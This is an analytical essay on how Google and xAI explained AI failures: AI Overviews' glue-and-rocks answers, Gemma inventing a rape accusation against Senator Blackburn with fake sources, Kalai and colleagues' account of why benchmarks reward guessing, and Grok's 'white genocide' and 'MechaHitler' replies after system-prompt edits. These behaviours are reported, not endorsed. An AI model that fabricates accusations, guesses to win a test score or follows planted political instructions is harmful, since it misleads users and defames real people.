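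For the rocks and the glue, Reid's more specific terms came with more specific repairs. A search engineer could have started work from her descriptions, but not from Kaplan's "industry-wide issue". She described the problem of misread pages almost as precisely, but was vague about its repair. The specific changes she listed affected when an Overview appears or which pages it may use, not how the model reads a page. She called the list a sample of more than a dozen improvements, so Google may also have worked on reading.

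The exact wording also lets outsiders check whether the repairs lasted. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in spring 2026 and recorded every Overview that appeared. Sites with little editorial control, such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, made up 14% of the links in Overviews but 50% of those on the first page of ordinary results. Overviews appeared on 7.5% of searches about politics, compared with 13.7% overall. Both results are consistent with what Google said it would do, though Xu and colleagues have no measurements from before the repairs.

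On 12 June 2024, almost two weeks after the post, Roytburg (2024), in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, still listed glue on pizza as a "persistent recommendation" of Overviews. The drop reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Shows For Only 15% Queries, Down From 84%* (2024) doesn't measure the effect of the May repairs, because the 84% figure comes from an earlier test version.

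### What else the precise words did

Reid's explanation also served Google's reputation. By denying that Overviews hallucinate like "other LLM products", she separated them from rival chatbots when "hallucination" stood for unreliable AI. The distinction has some technical basis, but Google has not applied it consistently. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) repeats that Overviews generally don't hallucinate. A few pages later, it warns that AI Mode, an experimental product that also combines Gemini with web search, might state false things confidently, "commonly known as 'hallucination'".

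She also wrote that "practically no one" had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread, and that some new searches seemed aimed at producing errors. In Benoit's terms, this is close to claiming provocation by users. Her complaint about faked screenshots is a plain denial. She wrote that Overviews with dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. If true, this was useful to say, because people who had seen those images needed to know they were fake.

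The phrase "data void" blames the web for the failure. It comes from research on search engines, where danah boyd used it in the title of a report, "Data voids: Where missing data can easily be exploited", cited in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026). That title suggests a void is a known weakness that a search company can prepare for. Google's ordinary search puts warning banners on some results pages for data voids, though *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) reports others without one. The programmer Simon Willison instead called the fault "gullibility" in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search* (2024), and considered it a basic trait of all language models. Better pages, or not answering, would address a data void, but fixing gullibility requires a model that checks what it reads against what it has already learned.

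Reid did not discuss the decision to launch. She wrote that Google had tested Overviews extensively, but that nothing compares with millions of people using a feature. Yet Google had earlier warnings. In November 2023, when the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2023) searched for the health benefits of eating glass, Google displayed a featured snippet (a passage copied from a web page and shown above the results) claiming that glass could help with weight loss. Shah and the linguist Emily Bender had also responded to a 2021 proposal by Google researchers with a paper arguing against using language models to answer searches authoritatively.

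A few days after her post, Reid was more direct with employees. According to a CNBC report that EMEA Tribune (2024) reprinted, she told a staff meeting that mistakes would occur, and that Google should keep releasing products and let employees and users help find the problems. That policy is defensible for a feature whose errors are mostly harmless, but choosing it moves the failure from Coombs's accidental cluster towards the preventable one. Her public post had described the failure only as an accident.

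### One violation per 7 million queries

Near the end of the post, Reid gave its only error figure, saying Google had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries on which Overviews appeared. This figure is not an error rate, for three reasons.

- It counts only Overviews that broke Google's content policies, meaning that they were potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited. A false but harmless answer, such as one about Andrew Johnson's degrees, need not count.
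- It counts only the violations that Google found. Reid did not say how many Overviews anyone had checked, or how.
- It divides by unique queries, so a question that a million people ask counts once, and so does a question that one person asks.

If Overviews had been wrong on 1% of those queries, there would have been 70,000 wrong answers for every violation in the figure. Some readers mistook the rate of violations for the rate of wrong answers. *Google Explains Improvements To its AI Overviews*, an article on the site of the marketing company uSERP, said that inaccurate answers had affected fewer than one in 7 million searches.

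Reid's only claim about accuracy was that Overviews were "on par with" featured snippets, and she gave no figure for either. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, later compared the two on 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy. When both appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent in 33% of cases. Two equally accurate features can still disagree often, but a parent who saw them disagree would not know which to follow.

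### When the retrieved pages do not contain the answer

Reid's argument depends on web pages keeping the model from making things up. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which several Google researchers co-wrote, tested what happens when the pages don't contain enough information to answer the question. The study called retrieved text sufficient if a reader could get a definite answer from it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The researchers then had a model sort questions by whether the retrieved text was sufficient, and it was 93% accurate on examples that people had labelled.

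When the retrieved text was insufficient, leading models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Retrieval also made them abstain less overall. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without retrieval and on only 18.6% with it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 84.1% to 52%. This was partly an improvement, because the models also got more answers right, but Joren and colleagues suspect that having any text makes a model more confident. They called the wrong answers hallucinations, six months after Reid had written that a product with retrieval generally doesn't produce them.

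Those models are now old, and newer experiments distinguish searches that find nothing useful from searches that return misleading text. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the supplied text and was given three true passages on unrelated subjects. It abstained all 147 times, even though it could answer about 84% of the questions with no text. A strict instruction can therefore stop a model from guessing when a search finds nothing useful, but it can also stop the model from giving correct answers.

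A misleading page is a harder problem. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on a passage whose correct answer had been replaced with a plausible wrong one, mixed with four passages that did not answer the question. Telling these models to abstain did not solve the problem. The rock query was a case of this kind, since the search had found one page, which was a joke. An instruction not to answer when the pages contain no answer would not have helped, because this page had one. Google's repair was to recognise the odd query and show no Overview, which avoids the problem but does not make the model better at spotting a joke.

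### How accurate Overviews were in 2026

Google has still not published comprehensive accuracy figures, so the best numbers come from outsiders. Besides Xu and colleagues, the company Oumi tested Overviews for the New York Times with a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, and Webb (2026) gives the results in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used health questions for which physicians had written marking criteria.

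| Study | Questions | Claims that the cited pages supported | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, March and April | Trending searches, about half of them on sport | 89% | Not measured |
| Webb, early 2026 | Hard factual questions with a single answer | 67% | 91% answered the question correctly |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September | Health questions, many of them long | About 57% of statements with a citation | 22% made a specific error that physicians had named in advance |

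The 22% figure applies to the 2,065 Overviews for which physicians had named an error to avoid. Overviews did better in emergencies, directing people to care with the right urgency 95% of the time.

The support figures differ partly because the questions and methods differ. Xu and colleagues compared claims with the full text of the cited pages, while Webb used only the passages that Google's links highlighted. An unsupported claim may also be true. Xu and colleagues could not read social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim that might rest on them, the unsupported share would fall from 11% to about 5%. Only 2.7% of claims contradicted a cited page outright.

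Google told Ortiz, in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, that Oumi's test had "serious holes" because it used one AI to grade another and its questions did not resemble real searches. The second objection has some force, since SimpleQA was built from questions that had tripped up earlier models. Oumi also sells the kind of checking software it used. Still, its comparison of two versions of Gemini on the same 158 questions is informative. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%, so the more accurate version gave more correct answers that readers could not fully confirm from the links.

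These results weaken Reid's account of why Overviews go wrong. Xu and colleagues found that source quality had little to do with whether an Overview represented its sources faithfully, so limiting satire and forum posts would leave most unsupported claims in place. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported a health answer and how accurate the answer was. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. One possible reason is that Gemini answers largely from its training and the product finds links to match, which would make Overviews more like the chatbots that Reid contrasted them with. Another is that the retrieved pages are out of date or incomplete. Google could test these explanations by running the same questions through the same model with search switched off.

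## Google's Gemma model and Senator Blackburn, 2025

In 2024, Google denied that AI Overviews generally hallucinate. In October 2025, after another of its products described a crime that never happened, a Google vice president told a US Senate committee that hallucination was a known issue with language models.

Gemma is a family of models that Google publishes for developers to build on. Anyone who accepts Google's licence can download a Gemma model and run it on their own computer. At the time of the hearing, people could also type questions to Gemma on AI Studio, a Google website for developers.

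### From the hearing to the second letter

The 29 October hearing was about government pressure on technology companies to remove posts. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, used part of her time to question Markham Erickson, Google's vice president for government affairs, about Gemma. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) records her telling him that Gemma had invented a child rape accusation against Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who was suing Google over such answers. Her side had then asked Gemma whether Blackburn had publicly defended Starbuck, and it answered that she had. Gemma supplied made-up news articles with both stories.

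Blackburn asked what Google was feeding the model. Erickson began to explain that Google trains on publicly available information, and she objected that a made-up story can't be public information. He replied, "it's well known that LLMs [large language models] will hallucinate. It's a known issue." He added that Google worked very hard to reduce the problem, and that he did not know the examples but would take her word for them.

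Kaplan had also called his chatbot's weakness "a known issue", and the phrase has the same drawback here, since it is an admission that Google knew beforehand. Later in the hearing, another senator asked Erickson why an early version of Gemini had drawn George Washington as a Black man. He called that "a mistake" and said Google had taken the product down, assigned teams to fix it and released it again only when satisfied. He listed no comparable steps for Gemma, though he had only just heard about the problem.

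The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with a second example. Someone had asked Gemma, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" Gemma made up an allegation by a state trooper and dated it to her 1987 campaign for the state senate. There was no such accusation and no such trooper, and her campaign was in 1998. Gemma's links led to error pages and unrelated articles. Blackburn wrote that this was "not a harmless 'hallucination'" but defamation.

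In her letter, Blackburn also asked whether the false accusation had come from the training data, from fine-tuning or from "inference-layer behavior", meaning how Google runs the model when someone uses it. She asked which tests and filters should have stopped it and why they had failed, and gave Google until 6 November to answer.

On the evening of 31 October, Google posted on X that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. TheFly's *Google says Gemma no longer available on AI Studio* reproduces the post, which did not mention Blackburn. Google wrote that AI Studio was for developers and required users to attest that they were developers, but that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions. "We never intended this to be a consumer tool or model," it wrote. Developers could still use Gemma through the API, which lets their own programs send it requests. eWeek's *Google Pulls Gemma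 AI After Defamation Claim* reports that Google also described hallucinations and sycophancy (going along with whatever the user seems to believe) as challenges for the whole industry, particularly for smaller open models.

Removing Gemma from the website is corrective action in Benoit's terms. It changed who could easily question Gemma but did not change the model. Google said it did this "to prevent this confusion", which implied that users were part of the cause.

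Karan Bhatia, another Google executive, answered Blackburn's letter on the day of her deadline. Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025) quotes his central claim, that the hallucinations were "technical issues common to large-language models impacting users across the political spectrum". He wrote that she could check this by entering a non-partisan name or the name of someone with different views. He added that problems arise when consumers use small open models, which are not "factual assistants", and when they enter "a misleading premise". In the passages Axios quoted, he did not say which of the causes Blackburn had listed was responsible.

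In a second letter to Pichai on 19 November, Blackburn (2025) wrote that Google had called the false answers "unavoidable". That is a stronger claim than Bhatia's word, "common", because companies can prevent many common faults. Her best argument was that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, did not invent an accusation when it got the same question, so the harm was "neither inevitable nor inherent to the technology" and followed from Google's "design and deployment choices". She also noted, correctly, that removing Gemma from AI Studio had no effect on the copies developers had already put into their own products. Google can't recall old copies of a downloadable model, even if it publishes a better version.

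### Was Gemma the wrong tool for the question?

Google's defence that Gemma was meant for developers has some merit. Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* (2025) called it the "one major caveat". Castro (2025), in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google’s AI* for the Center for Data Innovation, compares the model to an actor who gives medical advice on television. Small models are cheap and fast and can run on a phone. A developer who wants a chatbot to answer questions about a shop's return policy does not need it to know about senators. Castro also corrects Blackburn's claim that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model. That figure counts downloads rather than people, and it covers every Gemma model.

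Still, developers had reason to expect that Gemma could answer questions. *Gemma 3 model*, a page where the chip company NVIDIA offers Gemma to developers, calls the models "well-suited" to tasks "including question answering" and ready for commercial use. This does not flatly contradict Google, because question answering can mean finding an answer in a document a developer supplies. But Gemma's purpose explains only why it lacked knowledge about Blackburn, not why it made up a trooper and a set of news links instead of declining to answer. A shop that used Gemma in a chatbot wouldn't want it to invent things about customers either.

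Bhatia's point about a misleading premise fits the case less well. The question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" has no false premise, because it can be answered "no", whereas "Why did a trooper accuse Marsha Blackburn?" would have one. The earlier question, whether she had defended Starbuck, comes closer, since it suggests that there was something to defend him against. Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint* (2025) excerpts an Ars Technica report that called the rape question leading. The report made a stronger point about the settings, which AI Studio users could change in ways that made false answers more likely. Blackburn's letters do not give the settings or the size of the model, so nobody can repeat her test exactly.

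### What the comparison with Gemini proves

If Gemini answered as Blackburn reported, Google was able to build a product that did not invent a crime in reply to this question. That would refute a claim that every language model must do so, but it would not show what Google should have done differently with Gemma.

One answer is weak evidence because a model picks its words partly at random and may answer differently the next time. The timing also matters because Blackburn reported the result about three weeks after her first letter, when news sites had already covered the false accusation. If Gemini searched the web, it could have found articles explaining that the story was invented, which Gemma could not have had in October. Google could also have added a filter in the meantime.

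Gemini and Gemma also differ in several ways. Gemini is a larger model inside a consumer product, and Google can add web search, a system prompt and filters. A developer who downloads Gemma has to add these themselves. To find out which difference mattered, someone would have to change one at a time and ask the question many times in each condition.

| Comparison | What it would isolate | Repair if the answers differ |
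|---|---|---|
| A small Gemma model and a large one | The size of the model | Warn developers about the small one, or train it to decline such questions |
| Gemini with web search and without | Retrieval | Require a search for questions about real people |
| Gemma with an instruction to admit ignorance and without | The system prompt | Supply the instruction with the model |
| Blackburn's name and other senators' names | The person in the question | Look for political bias in training |

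Castro reports that the only Gemma model to give the false answer was a small version of Gemma 3 with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger Gemma 3 models and the models from other generations did not give it. Castro does not say how many times anyone asked each model, so the result is only suggestive. He presents it in Google's defence, but it partly supports Blackburn, because if a larger model from the same family avoids making the false accusation without being a consumer product, then it matters which models Google releases and where it lets people use them.

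### Why the charge of political bias needs other evidence

Blackburn also accused Google of "a consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures", citing false stories about herself and Starbuck, both conservatives. These examples can't show such a pattern without a count of the false stories Gemma generates about everyone else. If it generates false stories of crimes about any politician, some of them will be about conservatives.

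Castro also reports that the small model gave nearly identical answers when asked the same question about several Democratic senators. This result, which Bhatia had predicted, is evidence against deliberate targeting. But Castro doesn't name the senators or give any numbers. Google would have been more persuasive if it had published such a test instead of inviting a senator to run one.

Researchers have found political slant in other models using other methods. In *Directional Hallucinations* (2026), Wang, Cunningham and colleagues had four models answer questions about news articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, then identified sentences in the answers that the articles did not support. The rate of unsupported sentences differed only modestly with the source's politics. But a second program, trained to classify political stance, rated most of these sentences as left-leaning,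 even when the article came from a right-wing source. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) tested which parties models associate with good and bad conduct and found a "severe partisan asymmetry" for the United States. Models readily linked Republicans with embezzlement and protecting sexual offenders.

Both studies point to a gap in Google's reply, although neither is about Gemma's answer to Blackburn or suggests that anyone at Google intended a slant. Bhatia treated "technical issues" as the alternative to bias, but a model's guesses can be biased, so an answer can be both fabricated and politically slanted. Wang and colleagues found that models tend to fabricate where they are uncertain about the next word, and that in some models the same uncertainty also predicts a drift to the left.

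In May 2026, members of Congress asked AI companies whether they or any third party had audited how their models respond (Office of Rep. Lawler, *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election*, 2026). Such an audit would need to ask about many politicians from both parties, use the same wording for each, and publish the number of false accusations.

### The mathematics of inevitable errors

Erickson said that language models "will hallucinate", and Blackburn denied that this was inevitable. In a paper published eight weeks before the hearing, Kalai and colleagues proved that one kind of model must make errors and argued that other kinds need not.

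Their main result links writing to judging. Suppose there are V valid statements that a model might plausibly write and E plausible errors. Make a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and the other half are errors picked at random. Then turn the model into a judge of this test, by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E and rejecting the rest. The result is:

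error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the share of the training text that the judge accepts and the share of the model's own writing that it accepts. The reasoning behind the formula takes four steps:

1. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the errors. Each of those has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than 10% of what the model writes.
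2. Suppose it also wrongly rejects 10% of the valid text. If the model is well calibrated, about 10% of its own writing will consist of statements that the judge rejects.
3. Few of those can be valid. There are at most V of them, each with a probability of 1/E or less, so they take up at most V/E of the model's writing. The remainder are errors.
4. The model therefore writes errors about 20% of the time, while the judge is wrong on 10% of the test. That is where the factor of two comes from.

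The bound can be tight, as an example with birthdays shows. Suppose a model has no information about someone's date of birth and gives each of the 365 days an equal chance. With 364 wrong dates, the judge accepts any date whose probability is above 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, so the judge rejects them all. It is mistaken only on the valid date, which makes up half the test. The bound is therefore twice one half, minus 1/364, or 99.7%. The model writes a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

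How many birthdays does a model not know? Nobody can list the facts missing from a training text, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their weight. If many items in a sample turn up exactly once, then many others probably did not turn up at all, and the share of the sample made up of such single items estimates the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. For facts that follow no pattern, they prove that with at least 99% probability:

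error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and E is the number of wrong answers to each question. With a billion examples of birthdays, a fifth of which appear only once, the two correction terms subtract about one percentage point, so a well-calibrated model gets at least 19% wrong. With ten thousand examples, the corrections cancel the bound. Famous birthdays, like Einstein's, appear too often to be a problem.

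Both results depend on a small δ. Pretraining makes δ small, because a model that fits its training text as closely as possible will match it in this respect too. The guarantee of errors therefore applies to base models, which have only been through pretraining. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to anything else. This system is badly calibrated as a model of human writing, but post-training can move a model in that direction. They conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models".

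Google had post-trained Gemma 3 to follow instructions and chat, so no theorem implies that it had to invent a trooper. The birthday argument doesn't fit the question well either. Hardly anyone publishes a statement that a particular senator has never faced an accusation, so a model has to infer "no" from the absence of reports. If Castro is right that larger Gemma models managed this, that suggests a different cause, which Kalai and colleagues also discuss. The model may have been too limited for its task. Their example is a program that picks each word based only on the two words before it. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of", it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" without access to "She". If half the sentences begin with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

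The theory also has a limited notion of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework has "no *semantic* notion of truth". In that framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that is not in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 paper allows for errors in the ordinary sense but treats them all alike, so a wrong birthday and an invented rape allegation each count as one error.

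### How scoring rewards a guess

Post-training can remove these errors, but many remain, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the tests used to evaluate models. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains a fabrication. Right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing even when a model can search the web, if the search doesn't settle the answer.

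Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident. For a threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 0.75 gives 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper's text misprints this penalty as 2.) A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores, on average:

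0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.1 − 2.7 = −2.6

Without a penalty the same guess would gain 0.1. The table gives the average score for other levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 0.5) | Penalty 3 (threshold 0.75) | Penalty 9 (threshold 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
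| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model does better to abstain wherever the score is negative. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A wrong answer in a pub quiz hardly matters, but a false allegation of rape can ruin somebody, so even a threshold of 0.9 looks low for questions like Blackburn's. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, but they think it impractical to work out for every use, so they accept any threshold that the question states explicitly.

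### How much models still fabricate

Kalai and colleagues summarize the paper on OpenAI's website and give results there for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Oumi later used to test AI Overviews.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| "I don't know" | 1% | 52% |

On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, the older model wins by two points, although it gave almost three times as many wrong ones. A penalty of a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order. With a penalty of 3 points, both models would score far below zero. Even the newer, more cautious model would have scored higher by answering nothing, because it was right less than half the time when it answered.

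These figures don't measure the error rate in everyday use, because both models are old by the standards of late 2026 and SimpleQA is designed to be hard. In 2026 de la Fuente and colleagues found that 6% of English answers about voting were wrong, not counting outdated ones, and Xu and colleagues found that 2.7% of claims in AI Overviews contradicted a cited page. Both percentages include fabrications, misread pages and bad sources, because outsiders can't see which occurred.

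*In RAG We Trust?* found that a strict instruction can make a model abstain more often but also give fewer correct answers. Wang and colleagues' finding about uncertainty offers a more selective method. If inventions cluster where a model spreads probability over many possible next words, a developer can have the product stop or run a search at those points. This won't catch errors the model makes with high confidence.

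A small model may be as good as a large one at declining questions it can't answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues note that a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline any question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate whether its answer is correct. By their argument, Google could have prevented the answer about Blackburn by training a small Gemma model to decline questions about accusations against named people, without making it as knowledgeable as Gemini. Developers would have lost some correct answers, though Google had told them not to rely on Gemma for facts.

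## xAI's explanations of Grok's political outbursts, 2025

Meta and, in the Gemma case, Google blamed a weakness that all language models share. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, attributed the 2025 failures of its chatbot, Grok, to particular changes in the instructions it had given Grok. Grok answers people privately in an app and publicly on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can tag it in a thread to get a reply.

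### Two edits to the system prompt

In February 2025 users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore all sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet. xAI removed the line.

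On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Musk had often promoted this claim about attacks on white farmers, which the South African government strongly denies. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast asking Grok for a player's statistics. Grok supplied them and then started discussing white farmers. Newsday (2025) reports that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and also got an answer about white genocide.

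xAI published its explanation the following evening. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes it as saying that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot on X, which directed it "to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company said that someone had circumvented its review process. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, and to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code along with its edit history.

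### How an instruction reaches a question about baseball

When someone asks Grok about baseball, the model receives the system prompt, the earlier posts in the thread and the question as one continuous text, and it calculates each next word from all of it. No separate step removes instructions unrelated to baseball. The model learned only from examples, in post-training, to follow standing instructions when they apply, and it can make mistakes. A sentence about South Africa in the system prompt therefore makes words about South Africa more likely in every conversation.

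The baseball reply looks like an attempt to satisfy both the user and the prompt. "Is this true?" contained much less for the model to respond to, which may be why the whole answer followed the instruction. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that models don't precisely understand their system prompts.

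The evidence from May fits xAI's explanation well. Golbeck noticed that Grok made nearly identical points whatever people asked, which suggests it was following an instruction rather than guessing. The behaviour also stopped within hours, as it would if someone had deleted a line from the prompt.

The fixation alone would be weaker evidence of an instruction in the prompt. In 2024 Anthropic amplified a pattern inside a version of Claude, which then kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge without being instructed to in the prompt. Asking Grok doesn't help either. It gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci a supposed text of the May instruction, but Platformer warned that chatbots make such things up. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) points out that xAI never released the real text.

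### Five explanations in five days

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the weekend the company added instructions to Grok's published prompt not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. By Tuesday 8 July Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. xAI switched off Grok's text replies that day.

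The company and its owner then gave a series of explanations.

| Date | Who | Cause named | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Grok's official account | Training that "could be improved" | Block hate speech before it appears; update the model |
| 9 July | Musk | Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" | Make the model harder to manipulate |
| 9 or 10 July | Musk | "A system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok | Restore the earlier prompt |
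| 12 July | xAI | An update to an "upstream code path" that added deprecated instructions | Remove the instructions and rebuild the software that added them |
| 12 July | Musk | "Too much garbage" in the foundation model, the one underneath the chatbot | Wait for the next foundation model |

Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* quotes the first, Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) quotes the second, and PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* quotes the third. The long statement of 12 July is in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), and Maginative (2025) reproduces Musk's post of the same day.

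Some of these explanations are compatible. A regression is a change that breaks something that used to work, and a worse prompt could well make a model easier to manipulate. The two explanations of 12 July are harder to reconcile. *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* quotes xAI as writing that the update was "independent of the underlying language model", while Musk wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt and that the problem lay deeper than the prompt.

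"Independent" could mean that xAI had changed the instructions and left the model alone. *No, Grok, No*, a blog post by thezvi from the same week, lends this reading some support. It says that by all reports only the public bot on X misbehaved and the private Grok did not. If both ran on the same model, the difference must have come from the instructions and posts the model was given. But "independent" would be wrong if it were taken to mean that the model played no part in the result, because an instruction to be provocative can bring out antisemitic stock phrases only if the model has already learned them.

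### The instructions and the replies

According to xAI, the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed up for 16 hours, so it would have ended at about 3 p.m. on Tuesday. NPR saw Grok's text replies stop that afternoon. To find the cause, xAI ran "ablations", which here meant deleting a line from the instructions, repeating the same requests and checking whether the bad replies disappeared. It blamed three lines. The table compares them with what Grok posted and with Musk's explanation that Grok was too compliant.

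| Instruction xAI disclosed | Reply that fits it | Does "too compliant" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell it like it is" and don't be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" | Hitler, as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate" | Partly. A user asked for a name but did not suggest Hitler |
| Understand the post's tone, context and language and reflect them | A recommendation of a second Holocaust, after neo-Nazi accounts goaded it | Yes, and the instruction helps explain why it complied |
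| Reply "just like a human", keep it engaging and don't repeat the post | "Every damn time", a sneer at a Jewish surname | No. A user had asked who was in a screenshot |

Musk's explanation is what Benoit calls provocation, because it partly blames the users. That is fair for threads where neo-Nazis were trying to get such answers, but xAI had told Grok to match the tone of the posts it replied to. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University and former Twitter employee, told Engadget that Musk wasn't necessarily wrong, because manipulation is hard to guard against fully, but that manipulation didn't explain all the pro-Nazi posts.

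Were the three lines enough to cause them? An ablation can show that a line was necessary in that setting. It can't show that nothing else was. xAI published no figures from its experiments, and there are several reasons to suspect that other things contributed:

- Messing thought a change in training more likely than a single prompt line. He was speaking before xAI's long statement, though, about the published "politically incorrect" instruction.
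- thezvi was confident that adding that instruction to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have done nothing similar. The same post quotes a user who noticed that xAI had removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and search results two days earlier.
- Milder replies in the same vein, such as one about Jewish executives' influence on Hollywood, seem to have begun over the weekend, before the update that xAI blamed.
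- "Deprecated" instructions are ones that engineers have retired. If Grok had once run on these lines without praising Hitler, something else must have changed since. xAI did not say when they had last been in use.

### "Unauthorized" and "code path"

"Unauthorized" separates the company from a person inside it. Benoit would call this shifting the blame, and his objection to Exxon applies here too. xAI had hired this person, given them access to the prompt and run a review process that they could get around. It had also had a warning in February. (Amazon's "user error, not AI" in 2026 also put the fault on an individual.)

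The word "unauthorized" also implies that xAI's leadership did not approve the May edit. Readers have to take that on trust as long as the company won't say who made the decision. Engadget reports that many people suspected Musk of making the edit himself because of the hour, but neither the hour nor the fact that Musk shares the opinion identifies who did it.

A code path is a route through the steps of a program, and "upstream" means that these steps run before the text reaches the model. The phrase may describe exactly how the old lines got into Grok's instructions. But the lines were English sentences that somebody had written to make Grok blunter and more provocative. In Coombs's terms, "code path" presents the failure as a technical error, when much of it was an editorial decision that the software had brought back. Replies from the Grok account soon shortened the explanation further,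 to "a bug".

xAI nevertheless disclosed more than the phrase suggests. It quoted the offending lines, described their effects and wrote "we deeply apologize", which is what Coombs recommends for a preventable crisis. A reader who got past the opening could see that people had written the instructions. "Hallucination" gives an investigator nothing to look up, but both of xAI's names refer to a specific event, with a time, an author and a changed text. Anyone with access to the company's edit logs could confirm or refute them.

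### What outsiders could check

Publishing the prompts did help reporters. NPR and Fortune could report the July instructions within days, and NPR could report that xAI had removed the "politically incorrect" line on the Tuesday. Reporters could also test the prompts' effects. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its developer interface, each time adding a system prompt that xAI had used on a particular date. By the 11 July version of the prompt, the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but they still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A business version of Grok without these prompts gave more neutral answers. If the model stayed the same throughout, the prompts caused the shift, and the answers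 on abortion show that their influence was limited.

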